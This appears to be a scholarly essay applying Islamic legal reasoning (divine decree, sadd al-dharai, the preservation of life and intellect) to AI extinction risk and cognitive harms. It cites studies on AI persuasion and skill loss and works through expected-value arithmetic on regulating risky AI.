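Muslims believe that the world will end at an Hour known only to God (7:187). According to reports from the Prophet, signs will come first, including a false messiah and the return of Jesus, and people will still be alive when the Hour arrives. A believer may conclude that machines cannot end humanity early, since humanity is safe until the signs appear, and that no regulator can stop the Hour once it has come.

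The same reasoning would make it pointless to protect anyone's life. According to Qur'an 3:145, no one dies except by God's leave, at a fixed term. Jurists have never inferred from this that murder is harmless or that the sick should avoid doctors. When Umar turned back because of a plague, a companion asked whether he was running from God's decree. Umar replied that he was running from God's decree to God's decree. People can't infer what they may do during their lives from a belief about who determines when they die.

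Other reports support the same view. The Prophet told a man to tie up his camel and trust in God. He also said that someone who is holding a palm seedling when the Hour comes should plant it if he can, so an act can be worth doing even when it seems certain to come to nothing. Al-Muhasibi's answer to the Sufis who refused to earn a living also applies, because if trust belongs to the heart, a person can trust in God and still take precautions.

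Trust in God can even be a reason to avoid recklessness. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, Abdelnour (2025) urges Muslims to trust in God rather than in the tools he has enabled people to develop. A developer who assumes that a superintelligence will be kind places a great deal of trust in a tool.

The comparison with an individual's death is imperfect, however. A person does not know when he will die, so precautions always make sense for him, but the objector claims to know that humanity's term has not run out. If he is right, guarding against extinction is like guarding against something impossible. But he would have to be certain that the reports are authentic, that he understands them correctly, and that none of the signs has begun. Muslims have often been wrong about the signs, and a mistake this time could kill everyone.

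He would still have to worry about catastrophes short of extinction. Even if the reports guarantee that some people will be alive at the Hour, they don't say how many or in what condition. The Qur'an says that God destroyed entire peoples, such as Ad and Thamud. It also says that corruption has appeared on land and sea "because of what the hands of men have ..." (30:41). *Modern Technology, Preventive Ethics, and the Human Condition* applies that verse to the misuse of nature, which can harm future generations.

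Muslim environmentalists already reason this way. In *Averting the Existential Threat of the Planet*, Shaleh and Islam stress people's collective responsibility for managing natural resources. *Al-Mizan*, a Muslim covenant for the earth, lists climate change and species loss in its appraisal of the state of the earth. These writers believe in the Hour and still think people must look after the environment.

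An AI disaster that killed nine people in ten, or left the survivors permanently under the control of machines, would therefore be compatible with the reports but still a grave failure to preserve life. Some such disasters would also be existential risks, even though people survived. However, a believer who accepts only this reply has no reason to treat extinction as worse than the death of almost everyone. In practice he would probably support the same safeguards, because it would be hard to trust a system that could kill nine people in ten to spare the rest.

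### The risk from AI

Experts in 2026 still disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement lists human extinction among its concerns and has more than 71,000 signatures, though a petition can't show what most experts think. Another signatory, Stuart Russell, says that developers themselves see a significant chance of extinction (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) are doubtful. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support. Some authors assumed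 that machines would become conscious. The reviewers want regulators to study how companies and institutions use AI now. Their review has limits too, because they searched for papers in September 2024 and poor arguments for a danger do not show that the danger is small. A jurist who follows AbuTaleb and colleagues' rule about knowing the facts would have to report that well-informed people disagree.

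### Chaudhary's objection

Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, has a more basic objection to superintelligence than its probability. In *The Future and the Artificial* (2024), he describes AI as central to a "metaphysical research programme". He argues that modern science removed religious ideas from its picture of the world, and that technologists are now reintroducing them in scientific terms. Their account of humanity's origins and future has machine intelligence spreading life and consciousness through the cosmos. He briefly mentions the "fearful" proponents of superintelligence alongside the enthusiastic ones. He also thinks that anyone who sets out to imagine a good future with AI has already accepted that AI is inevitable.

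Chaudhary finds precedents for AI in the Qur'an's account of Moses. Pharaoh's sorcerers made ropes and staffs look like living snakes, which helped to keep a tyrant in power. He thinks AI engineers likewise make lifeless objects seem to act, while the data centres and human workers behind them stay out of sight. Later, a man called al-Samiri persuaded the Israelites to melt down their gold and make a calf that seemed to low, and they worshipped it. Chaudhary compares this to companies using humanity's art and writing to make language models, which some people revere.

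Chaudhary's objection is a fair warning against adopting the secular case for preventing extinction in full. Some of its proponents look forward to vast numbers of digital minds living across space. A Muslim who used that prospect to show how much would be lost through extinction would be adopting the cosmology he rejects.

The six-step argument requires only a machine that people cannot control and that can cause their deaths, whether or not it is alive or understands anything. The comparison with sorcery fails here because the sorcerers' snakes could not bite, while software that controls a weapon can kill even if its intelligence is an illusion. Chaudhary himself accepts that some AI techniques work. A fear is also not mistaken just because it has religious origins.

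Chaudhary asks that individuals and communities be able to refuse AI without suffering for it. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics fear, it would threaten even a village that refused it, so only a worldwide refusal would protect people. A year later, the Future of Life Institute, which published his essay, asked for something close to a worldwide refusal when it made public support a condition of developing superintelligence. Chaudhary could endorse that condition without believing the predictions about superintelligence.

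### A being more capable than humans

In *Answering Divine Love* (2023), Yusuf Çelik treats a superintelligence that exceeds humans in intelligence and power as a real possibility and asks what would still make humans special. He starts with the angels in the Qur'an, who could not understand why God would create a creature as harmful as humans when he already had perfect worshippers. Premodern Sunni commentators answered by pointing to human knowledge and humanity's stewardship of the earth. Çelik thinks superintelligence would remove both distinctions.

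Abdelnour takes his own answer from the mystic Ibn al-Arabi (d. 1240), that God loves to be known and humans are distinctive in how fully they can respond to that love. They do so partly by imitating divine virtues that defy ordinary logic (Abdelnour's examples are mercy and forgiveness) and partly through their own weakness and need. Participants at CILE's winter school discussed a similar idea about human vulnerability.

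Çelik's paper is relevant to extinction because some technologists would not regard the replacement of humans by machines as a loss. If people mattered because of their intelligence, a more intelligent successor might look like an improvement. In Çelik's view, no amount of intelligence makes up for the loss of a creature that can forgive. But he also writes that a superintelligence would already respond in part to God's love, though it would have to go further to respond as well as humans can. This seems to leave open the possibility that it could one day do so.

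If AI came to have the qualities thought to make humans distinctive, those qualities would no longer be a reason to prevent it from replacing humans, but the objectives of sharia would still provide one. Jurists protect the life of a person who is neither clever nor forgiving, and they value human offspring without asking whether something better could take their place. An argument from the preservation of life is therefore safer if it does not depend on a claim about what makes humans unique.

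### Muslims on superintelligence

The clearest Muslim endorsement of fears of extinction is Assahifa's *Is Artificial Intelligence Haram?*, an essay by a Moroccan-American professor emeritus at the University of New England in the United States. He claims that AI's creators intend to destroy the descendants of Adam and replace them with immortal machines. Following the historian David Noble, he traces this ambition to medieval Christians who hoped that practical crafts would restore what Adam lost in the Fall. He wants Muslim scholars to rule on the matter, which he calls a "golden opportunity" for them.

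His argument rests more on preserving religion than on preserving life. In the professor's view, God chose mortal creatures of clay as his representatives on earth, so trying to replace them is a grave form of disbelief. The attempt would therefore be wrong even if it had no chance of succeeding. His evidence about motives is weak because it consists largely of quotations from people who predict or welcome a successor to humanity, such as Elon Musk's remark that humanity could be a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. These quotations show what some influential people think, but not that everyone who builds AI has the same aim. The professor also describes a growing consensus in science and technology that humanity is close to extinction, which is hard to reconcile with the disagreement among experts.

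The professor and Chaudhary agree that the idea of superintelligence has religious roots, but they draw nearly opposite lessons from this. Chaudhary considers talk of superintelligence an illusion that serves the powerful, whereas the professor considers it a plan that the powerful intend to carry out. A government that accepted the professor's view would want to inspect laboratories, and one that accepted Chaudhary's might teach people how the machines work.

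Outright rejections are harder to find. Abdelnour reports that Shoaib Malik presents the risks of AI as intellectual provocations, not existential dangers. But the discussion concerns AI's effect on Islamic scholarship and belief, so "existential" may not refer to extinction. Malik thinks AI could add to the variety of Islamic legal opinion, and a person could agree while fearing that a future system might kill everyone. Abdelnour himself dismisses the fear that AI will become "god-like" as a misunderstanding of technology and theology, but he is discussing idolatry, and a machine can be dangerous without resembling a god.

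Few prominent Muslims appear in the public campaigns. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reports that the Future of Life Institute released its statement on 22 October 2025 with more than 800 signatories. Hardin's press release names two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and a papal adviser on AI, Paolo Benanti, but no Muslim leader. It names only a small fraction of the signatories, so Muslim scholars may have signed without being mentioned. The religious support discussed in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* was also Christian.

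Muslims have a more visible part in a project that began a week later. The Institute for Security and Technology's (IST) *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) announced practical tools to help pastors, imams and religious teachers guide their communities through the risks of AI. The Future of Life Institute supports the project. Ali-Reza Bhojani, who teaches Islamic ethics at the University of Birmingham, appears in IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI Partners*. His participation shows an interest in AI's risks generally, but not necessarily a view on extinction. Imams are also more likely to hear questions about chatbots and jobs than about extinction.

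### Whose duty it would be

Furber classes duties towards future generations as communal, because no single task requires every Muslim to take part. Furber quotes Ibn Ashur's distinction between benefits that require everyone's participation, which bind each individual, and benefits that one person or group can secure, which are communal duties. Ibn Ashur's examples of communal duties are rescuing a drowning person and putting out a fire that is consuming people's homes.

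Preventing extinction is only partly a collective duty. Ibn Ashur's example of an individual duty is the preservation of life. If a thousand laboratories take care and one does not, the careless one can still cause the disaster, so each developer has an individual duty not to put everyone at risk, however careful the others are. Safety research, inspection and the drafting of laws are collective duties, because they need only enough competent people.

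Most Muslims are not developers, so for them the duty would be communal. It would lapse only when enough people were working on the problem to solve it, not merely because some researchers, Muslim or not, had already started. Until then, those who can help remain responsible according to their ability. A shopkeeper can do very little, but a government that finances advanced AI can refuse to fund systems that nobody knows how to control.

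## How likely a harm must be before it counts

Almost any act might kill someone, so a duty to prevent extinction is of little use until jurists say how likely the danger must be. A jurist who waited for proof that an AI system could wipe out humanity would act too late. Classical jurists accepted different degrees of likelihood for different kinds of act, and al-Ghazali set the strictest standard in his case of the captives.

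### The captives and the sinking ship

Al-Ghazali lets defenders shoot at an enemy shielded by Muslim prisoners only if doing so is necessary, certain to achieve its purpose, and in the interest of the whole community. Laludin and Ali (2006), in *Al-Maslahah (Public Interest) with Special Reference to al-Imam al-Ghazali*, explain how each condition can fail. Shooting is unnecessary if the enemy shelters behind the prisoners in a fortress, because the defenders can leave the fortress alone without being conquered. The benefit is uncertain if the defenders are not sure that shooting will bring victory. The interest is not universal if only a few people stand to gain, so al-Ghazali forbids passengers on a sinking ship to throw one overboard to save the rest, and forbids a starving group to kill and eat one of its members.

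Killing a laboratory's staff to prevent extinction would fail the test of certainty, and it would also fail the test of necessity if a milder measure, such as cutting off the electricity, would stop the work. Delaying an AI system kills no one directly, so it need not pass either test. Quoting al-Ghazali to show that a danger must be certain before a government may restrict AI misapplies a condition he set for killing.

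Laludin and Ali also find that al-Ghazali did not require certainty or universality for every public benefit. He defended the punishment for drinking wine by reasoning that establishing the likelihood of something is like establishing the thing itself. Drunkards are likely to slander people, though not all do. He also accepted puberty as the sign of mature judgement, although some people reach it later. In an earlier book, *Shifa al-Ghalil*, he wrote that a benefit can support a ruling whether it concerns all of humanity, the majority, or a single person in a rare case.

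The modern scholars al-Buti and Hussain Hassan argue that al-Ghazali made even necessity a condition only in the case of the captives. Laludin and Ali disagree, because al-Ghazali says in *al-Mustasfa* that a need or a refinement cannot normally support a ruling by itself. The dispute doesn't affect the case of extinction, since preserving life is a necessity on either reading.

Delaying a system can still mean that patients die whom it would have cured. But al-Ghazali prefers letting people die to killing them, since he forbids the passengers to kill even though they may all drown. By the same reasoning, failing to save the patients would be less serious than killing them. The developer is arguably more like the defenders, because he endangers people without their consent to benefit others. But the defenders know that they will kill the captives, whereas the developer only takes a risk,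 as does anyone who drives a car or runs a chemical plant. A jurist therefore can't use al-Ghazali's cases to determine how large a risk is too large.

### Acting on probable belief

Jurists settle most questions without certainty. In *al-Mustasfa*, al-Ghazali writes that revelation obliges a judge to accept the "dominant probability" of the evidence, even though the witnesses may be lying (translated by Ebrahim Moosa in Arabi, Powers and Spectorsky's *Islamic Legal Thought*, 2013). Ordinary Muslims likewise have to follow a mufti who may be mistaken.

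A judge can therefore sentence someone accused of murder to death on the word of two witnesses, without the certainty that al-Ghazali demands before anyone shoots the captives. The standards probably differ because everyone knows the captives are innocent, whereas the evidence suggests that the accused is guilty.

Izz al-Din ibn Abd al-Salam (d. 1262), a Shafi'i jurist, made probable belief the normal basis for pursuing benefits and avoiding harms. In his book *Qawa'id al-Ahkam*, he observed that merchants travel because they expect a profit and farmers sow because they expect a harvest. He thought it wrong to give up benefits that usually come about just because such expectations are occasionally false.

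This principle allows a government to act on an unproven danger from AI, as long as the danger is probable. It is also a reason to build AI that will probably do good. Legal theorists distinguish probable belief (zann), which favours the likelier of two possibilities, from mere supposition (wahm), which is the less likely one, and doubt (shakk), when the two seem equally likely. If a jurist thinks AI has a one in twenty chance of causing extinction, that possibility is wahm, and according to a maxim in the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, mere supposition carries no weight.

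Jurists illustrate the maxim with possibilities that have no evidence behind them, such as an unknown heir who might turn up after a judge has divided an estate. The judge need not hold back a share for him. If a witness said the dead man had probably had a second family abroad, the judge would have a reason to investigate. Warnings about AI are closer to the second case when they come from people who understand the technology and can explain how the disaster would happen. Their reasons may still be bad, but a jurist has to examine them before dismissing the danger as mere supposition.

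### Blocking the means to harm

Under the doctrine of sadd al-dharai, jurists forbid an otherwise permitted act because of what it leads to. Shamsuddin (2024), in *Statistical Evaluation of Conduciveness in Sadd al-Dharāʾiʿ*, traces the doctrine to passages such as Qur'an 6:108, which tells Muslims not to insult the gods of polytheists, who might insult God in return. He follows the modern scholar al-Burhani, who separates the permitted act, the prohibited result, and the tendency of the act to produce that result. Al-Burhani requires at least a strong suspicion that the act will lead to the result. With AI, writing software is permitted and killing everyone is prohibited, so a jurist only has to assess the tendency of the software to lead to those deaths.

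Al-Shatibi graded acts by that tendency. Kamali, in *Principles of Islamic Jurisprudence*, explains the four grades with traditional examples.

| How often the act leads to harm | Example | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly | Digging a pit at an unlit entrance | Jurists forbid it, and the digger pays damages |
| Predominantly | Selling grapes to a winemaker, or weapons in wartime | Malikis and Hanbalis forbid it; scholars disagree about the other schools |
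| Often, but not predominantly | Selling on credit and buying back for less | Malikis and Hanbalis forbid it; Hanafis and Shafi'is permit it |
| Rarely | Growing grapes, or digging a well away from passers-by | Jurists permit it |

Al-Shatibi thought jurists agreed that sales in the second grade were invalid, but Abu Zahra and Badran, two modern scholars of legal theory, report that only the Malikis and Hanbalis forbid them.

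The four Sunni schools disagree about the third grade. Suppose a merchant sells a garment for ten coins, payable in six months, and buys it back at once for eight. The customer now has eight coins and owes ten in six months, so the two sales amount to a loan at interest, which Islamic law prohibits. Some people make such sales to disguise a loan and others have honest reasons. Malik and Ahmad ibn Hanbal, who founded the Maliki and Hanbali schools, forbade them as a precaution. Abu Hanifa and al-Shafi'i, who founded the other two, allowed them unless there was certainty or a dominant probability that they would lead to interest. Kamali prefers the stricter view because he finds evidence in the Sunna that a likelihood of harm can override an act's original permissibility.

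The schools are closer in practice than this disagreement suggests. Wan Hassan, Abdullah and Man find in *Pemikiran Imam al-Syafi‘i Mengenai Sadd al-Dhara’i‘ Sebagai Sumber Hukum* that al-Shafi'i, who is said to have left the doctrine out of his sources of law, applied it indirectly in many of his opinions. Shamsuddin reports that the Zahiris reject it altogether, but he also cites a 1995 decision of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy that affirms it. The Academy later made permissibility the default for AI, so a jurist who accepts both decisions has to work out how likely a harm must be to override that default.

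Jurists usually assign an act to a grade by judgement, and the boundaries are hard to maintain. Kamali describes the third grade as one where harm has no dominant probability, but then says the sale with a buyback has a dominant probability of leading to interest. If he is right about the sale, it belongs in the second grade.

Shamsuddin complains that relying on judgement makes scholars' rulings inconsistent and proposes using statistics. For the garment sale, a researcher could ask a thousand customers why they made the deal. A hospital could count how often its diagnostic software leads doctors into serious errors. But AI has never caused an extinction, so any figure for that risk has to come from arguments about how the systems work and how people will use them. Failures in tests and smaller accidents can inform the estimate.

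Ibn Taymiyya offers another way to recognise a dangerous means. According to Shamsuddin, he would block an act that people are naturally inclined towards or that frequently leads to something prohibited. Very few people want humanity to die out, but developers who compete for money and prestige are obviously tempted to release systems before testing them properly. A regulator can look for signs of that temptation in their deadlines and spending. This would justify rules on testing more easily than a complete ban, because haste is the part of the danger that the regulator has evidence of.

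### A worked example

Suppose an AI system would certainly save 10 million lives through better medicine, but had a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and the example counts only lives.

The expected number of deaths is the number of people who might die multiplied by the probability that they will. Five per cent of 8 billion is 400 million, forty times the 10 million lives saved. Expected deaths equal lives saved when the risk is 0.125%, or one in 800. Above that level, a person who judged only by expected value would not build the system.

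Al-Shatibi did not put numbers on his grades, so comparing this with them requires choosing some. The table below assumes that a harm is predominant above 50%, frequent between 20% and 50%, and rare below 20%.

| Assumed risk of extinction | Expected deaths | Verdict by expected value | Verdict by likelihood alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | Build | All four schools permit it |
| 5% | 400 million | Do not build | All four schools permit it |
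| 30% | 2.4 billion | Do not build | Malikis and Hanbalis forbid it; Hanafis and Shafi'is permit it |
| 60% | 4.8 billion | Do not build | Malikis and Hanbalis forbid it; scholars disagree about the others |

On these assumptions, the two methods give opposite answers for every risk between 0.125% and 20%. Lowering the boundary between rare and frequent to 10% would narrow the disagreement, but the methods would still disagree about the 5% case. A jurist could agree with expected value across that whole range only by calling a one-in-800 chance frequent, which no ordinary use of the word allows.

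The grade also depends on what the jurist counts as the act. If fourteen laboratories each ran a project with an independent 5% risk of disaster, the probability of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. The harm is rare for each project but predominant for all fourteen together. Al-Shatibi's examples are general practices, such as selling grapes to winemakers, and a regulator who licenses the whole industry has to consider the combined risk, even though each laboratory could reply that it answers only for its own 5%. The regulator would then have a case for restriction under the ordinary grades, without giving extra weight to the size of the disaster.

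### Whether a greater harm needs less likelihood

Whether a 5% risk from a single project counts depends on whether the size of the harm lowers the likelihood that jurists require. One reason to think it does is their reasoning about acts that rarely do harm. They permit growing grapes, which feeds many people, although someone occasionally turns the fruit into wine. Kamali explains that jurists overlook the possible harm because the benefit is more likely. That reasoning assumes that the harm and the benefit are roughly similar in size. If one grape harvest in twenty killed everyone on earth, it would be perverse to permit vineyards on the ground that the other nineteen produced good fruit. Ibn Taymiyya's rule of giving precedence to whichever is stronger, the good or the harm, would also lead to a ban on these vineyards if strength includes size as well as likelihood.

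Jurists also expect people who cause harm to pay for it. A man who digs a pit, for example, is liable for injuries it causes. Compensation makes a risky but useful activity easier to tolerate. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so this reason for tolerating rare harms would not apply.

Two classical rulings seem to confirm that serious harms need less proof, but neither is decisive. All the schools forbid an unmarried man and woman to be alone together because it might lead to adultery, but they disagree about the sale that might lead to interest. They could agree about the first because adultery is so serious. But there are also reports of the Prophet forbidding such meetings, and jurists would follow those reports however likely they thought adultery was.

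The second ruling concerns water heated by the sun. Shafi'i jurists discourage people in hot countries from washing in it if it has stood in metal vessels, because of a belief that it could cause leprosy. They don't forbid it, and they drop their disapproval when no other water is available. A rare but terrible disease was enough to justify a caution that was easy to follow. A jurist could apply the same reasoning to a developer choosing between two designs for a medical system, one of them easier to control. He could tell the developer to use the safer design even if he thought the other was unlikely to cause a disaster. The ruling is less useful when the safer design would save far fewer patients, since the Shafi'is dropped their caution when following it became a hardship.

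AbuTaleb and colleagues already accept that jurists may restrict AI to prevent greater harms that are not "immediate or certain", and give the example of people growing used to spiritual guidance from machines. If that possibility justifies restricting a religious chatbot, it is hard to see why an uncertain threat to everyone's life would not justify restricting a more dangerous system. They could reply that Muslims lose little by asking a scholar instead of a chatbot, whereas holding back medical AI could lead to deaths. But they would then be conceding that the required likelihood depends on what is at stake.

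In the case of the captives, however, al-Ghazali required certainty even though the defenders might save the whole Muslim community, so he did not let the size of the interest make up for doubt. But this is weak evidence about licensing or delay, which he does not discuss there.

The more serious worry is abuse, because anyone who could imagine a large enough disaster could demand a ban on almost anything. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Jurists recognised a smaller version of this problem. Kamali warns against relying too heavily on sadd al-dharai and describes an honest man who refuses to look after an orphan's property for fear of misusing it. If every honest man refused, the orphans would be worse off. The Maliki jurist Ibn al-Arabi therefore wanted to block a means only where the Qur'an or the Sunna identifies the evil it leads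 to. This requirement prevents jurists from inventing new evils, but it would not stop someone from exaggerating the chance of extinction, because mass death is plainly an evil in both sources.

Refusing to build AI also carries remote risks. Halting AI might deprive humanity of a tool for stopping a future pandemic that could conceivably cause extinction. A jurist who counts every remote danger of building AI has to count these dangers too. Evidence and plausible mechanisms then matter more than the imagined size of the disaster. Without them, he would be comparing two invented probabilities and could justify either course.

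The more severe a possible harm is, the lower the probability at which it should count, provided some evidence supports the danger. It would be unreasonable to treat a 5% risk of extinction like a 5% risk of a bad harvest. Al-Shatibi's grades work well for sales and wells because the possible harms are limited. Applying them unchanged to extinction would extend them far beyond their original examples, and a jurist who did so would need to defend that choice as carefully as one who wanted to lower the threshold.

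### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle in environmental law is similar. Under the version governments adopted at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when serious or irreversible damage threatens. Stricter versions require the developer of a technology to prove that it is safe. Muslim legal scholars have discussed the principle mostly in connection with genetically modified organisms, and some have based it on public benefit and sadd al-dharai.

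Either allowing or banning genetically modified crops could cause serious harm. *The Islamic perspective of applicability of the precautionary principle in international trade* (Ansari and Zainudin, 2013) starts from the view that poorer countries need these crops to feed their growing populations. If so, a ban meant to avoid an uncertain risk to health might cause hunger. Other Muslim writers urge more caution because modified crops might damage people's health or cause traditional varieties to die out.

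Bouzenita (2010), in *Islamic Legal Perspectives on Genetically Modified Food*, quotes a ruling that permits genetic engineering in microbes, animals and plants within the rules of the sharia, "in what realizes benefits and turns away harm". She also reports that the Syrian jurist Wahbah al-Zuhayli defended the promise of genetic engineering for crop yields and medicine. The ruling's wording would suit AI equally well, but it does not settle what to do when a technology will probably help and might do terrible damage, so it could be used to argue for either permission or refusal.

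Modified crops are also an imperfect precedent for advanced AI. A government that doubts a new seed can often confine it to a test field, compare its effects with those of ordinary seed, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Even if a modified plant escaped and damaged other crops, people could still respond. If an AI system escaped human control, people might be unable to recover from even the first serious failure, so regulators have to rely more on evidence gathered before release.

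The Rio version suits the worked example better than a complete ban because it covers measures short of prohibition. Suppose the 10 million lives would be saved evenly over ten years and five years of testing would reduce the risk of extinction from 5% to 1%. Even if later gains never made up for the delay, waiting would lead to 5 million deaths and avoid 320 million expected deaths. Waiting would still be worthwhile if testing reduced the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, which would avoid 8 million expected deaths.

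The calculation does not justify releasing the system after five years, because a remaining risk of 1% would still mean 80 million expected deaths, well above the number of lives the system would save. It also would not justify a five-year delay if testing had no effect on the risk, because patients would die during the delay and no one would be safer. A jurist who ordered the delay would need evidence that the tests could find dangerous behaviour and that the developers would correct it.

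## Preservation of intellect and harms to knowledge

Researchers have run several experiments on how AI affects people's thinking. Their results matter for the preservation of intellect (hifz al-aql), an objective that AI could undermine without killing anyone. Classical jurists illustrated this objective with the ban on wine, so anyone who applies it to chatbots has to explain what chatbots and wine have in common.

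### Intellect and accountability

The word aql comes from a root meaning to bind, and Muslim writers use it in several related senses. In law, it is the soundness of mind that makes a person accountable. According to a well-known saying of the Prophet, a sleeper is not accountable until he wakes, a child until he matures, and an insane person until he recovers. In theology, aql is the faculty with which people understand revelation and tell truth from falsehood. Al-Ghazali, in *Ihya' 'Uloom al-Din*, describes it as the source and foundation of knowledge, which grows from it as fruit grows from a tree. Philosophers also distinguished stages in its development. According to *Conceptual Definition*, Ibn Sina described four, comparing the lowest to an infant's capacity to learn to write and a higher one to a trained scribe's ability to write whenever he likes.

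Accountability (taklif) depends on intellect (aql) because God's law consists of commands, and a command makes sense only when addressed to someone who can understand it and choose whether to obey. *The Interface of Maqashid al-Shariah with Human Cognitive Capacity and AI Innovation* (Thaib, Andriyaldi and Rosita, 2025) attributes this reasoning to al-Ghazali, who thought people answer for their acts because their intellect can distinguish between options. *An Overview of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Issues* (Mustapha, Kamaruddin and Che Haron, 2025) applies it to machines and concludes, as Ghaly does, that people must answer for an AI system's mistakes.

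The threshold for legal accountability (taklif) is low. A sane adult who cannot read is as accountable as a professor, so AI could make people more gullible or worse at arithmetic without making them less accountable. Letting a machine make a decision does not remove accountability either. A man who lets a chatbot decide whether he should divorce his wife still has to answer for the divorce. Many jurists similarly hold a man to a divorce he pronounces while drunk if he chose to get drunk. Thaib and colleagues' claim that handing moral decisions to machines risks undermining taklif is therefore wrong if read literally, but it is more convincing if it concerns how well people can meet their obligations. The husband who relies on a chatbot, for example, may lose the practice he needs to make good decisions about his marriage.

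### From the ban on wine to education and free inquiry

The Qur'an first told Muslims not to pray while drunk, but to wait until they knew what they were saying (4:43). A later passage tells them to avoid wine altogether, because Satan uses wine and gambling to cause enmity and keep people from prayer (5:90–91). Jurists inferred that the purpose was to preserve the intellect, though neither passage names it. The earlier verse best supports this inference, since it makes worship depend on understanding one's own words.

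The ban on intoxicants protects intellect in the minimal, legal sense by keeping people from disabling a capacity they already have. Modern authors also want to develop that capacity. Mustapha and colleagues cite the verses Muslims regard as the first revealed to the Prophet, which begin with the command to read or recite (96:1–5), and count personalised teaching and academic excellence as ways of preserving the intellect. Thaib and colleagues extend the objective to the "quality and freedom of thought".

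Extending the preservation of intellect to freedom of thought goes further than extending it to education, because a government can pay for schools and still censor what they teach. An official who believes false ideas harm the mind can cite this objective when he bans a book, and his critics can cite it too if they believe people learn to reason by encountering ideas they may have to reject. If a ministry wants to block a chatbot that contradicts the official history textbook, the objective supports blocking it only if the ministry can show that the chatbot makes people reason worse, and disagreement with the textbook doesn't show that.

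### Analogy with intoxicants

A jurist can reason from the ban on wine to a ruling on AI in two ways. One is strict analogy (qiyas), which extends a known ruling to a new case that has the same trigger (illa). Jurists held that intoxication is the trigger for the ban on wine, so they also forbade hashish, which intoxicates but is neither a drink nor made from grapes.

The analogy between AI and intoxicants fails for nearly all uses of AI, because they do not intoxicate the user. Wine is forbidden even to people who can easily stop drinking, so the compulsive use of some apps does not make them analogous to wine. The analogy would also be too broad, since most jurists forbid even an amount of wine too small to intoxicate. If AI counted as an intoxicant, asking it even one question would be forbidden.

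The other way is to reason from the purpose of the ban. If God forbade wine to protect people's reasoning, then the same objective covers anything else that seriously threatens it, whether or not it intoxicates. Most authors who connect AI with hifz al-aql argue this way, usually without saying that they have given up strict analogy. This test is vaguer, because drunkenness is easy to recognise but people disagree about what counts as a serious threat to reasoning.

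Older inventions also seem to fail the vaguer test. Some early Muslims opposed writing down the Prophet's sayings, partly because they feared that people would rely on written texts and stop memorising. Calculators have made many people worse at mental arithmetic, and advertisers try to change what people want without improving their judgement. A jurist who condemns AI for such effects has to explain why the same objection does not rule out books and calculators.

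*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts calculators, which perform a narrow set of operations, with current AI, which will attempt almost any problem, rarely refuses and answers at once. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, but a chatbot can take over that decision. AI also differs from a book because it can answer readers' objections, and its operator can instruct it to persuade them.

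These are differences of degree, so they don't justify treating all AI as suspect and all books as safe. Purposive reasoning works better when applied to particular uses of a technology than to the technology itself. A book of forged sayings of the Prophet harms the intellect, and so does some advertising, while a chatbot that makes a pupil attempt a problem before helping may strengthen it. The jurist therefore needs evidence about each use, and different evidence for each of four kinds of harm to knowledge: deception by false content, dependence that weakens skill, manipulation of belief, and the replacement of human judgement that people had good reason to trust.

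### False content

A chatbot can invent a saying of the Prophet or misstate a crime figure, and the harm is greatest if readers cannot tell. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that people are bad at spotting false claims. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations, in which an AI system or a human tried to change someone's mind about a British political issue or persuade them to give to charity. Software extracted the factual claims from the conversations and checked them against the web.

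The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (r = 0.05) with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". People who heard false claims also felt they had learned a lot, about as much as people who heard true ones. But the participants had little reason to check anything, and the fact-checking software may have made mistakes.

In the same experiments, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Luettgau and colleagues reporting that talking to AI increases political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. A voter who consults an accurate model instead of a misleading leaflet is better off, but she cannot tell from the conversation whether the model is accurate.

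### Dependence and lost skill

Cognitive offloading is the use of a tool, such as a shopping list, to reduce mental effort. It usually improves performance while the tool is available. Liu and colleagues tested what happens afterwards in three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. One group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and a control group worked without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems.

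| Task | People analysed | Solved without AI (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

Part of the large gap in the first experiment may come from how participants were selected. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the practice problems, but weaker participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. In the second experiment, they selected people using a test taken before anyone had access to AI. The gap shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant. The reading experiment suggests that the effect is not limited to fractions.

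How people used the AI seems to matter a great deal. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. But the participants chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked for hints may have been more motivated from the start.

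Other research suggests the same. Liu and colleagues report an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which practising mathematics with GPT-4 made secondary-school pupils worse at working unaided, while a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of people learning logic puzzles, likewise treats how often learners ask for help as less important than whether they keep making an effort themselves while help is available.

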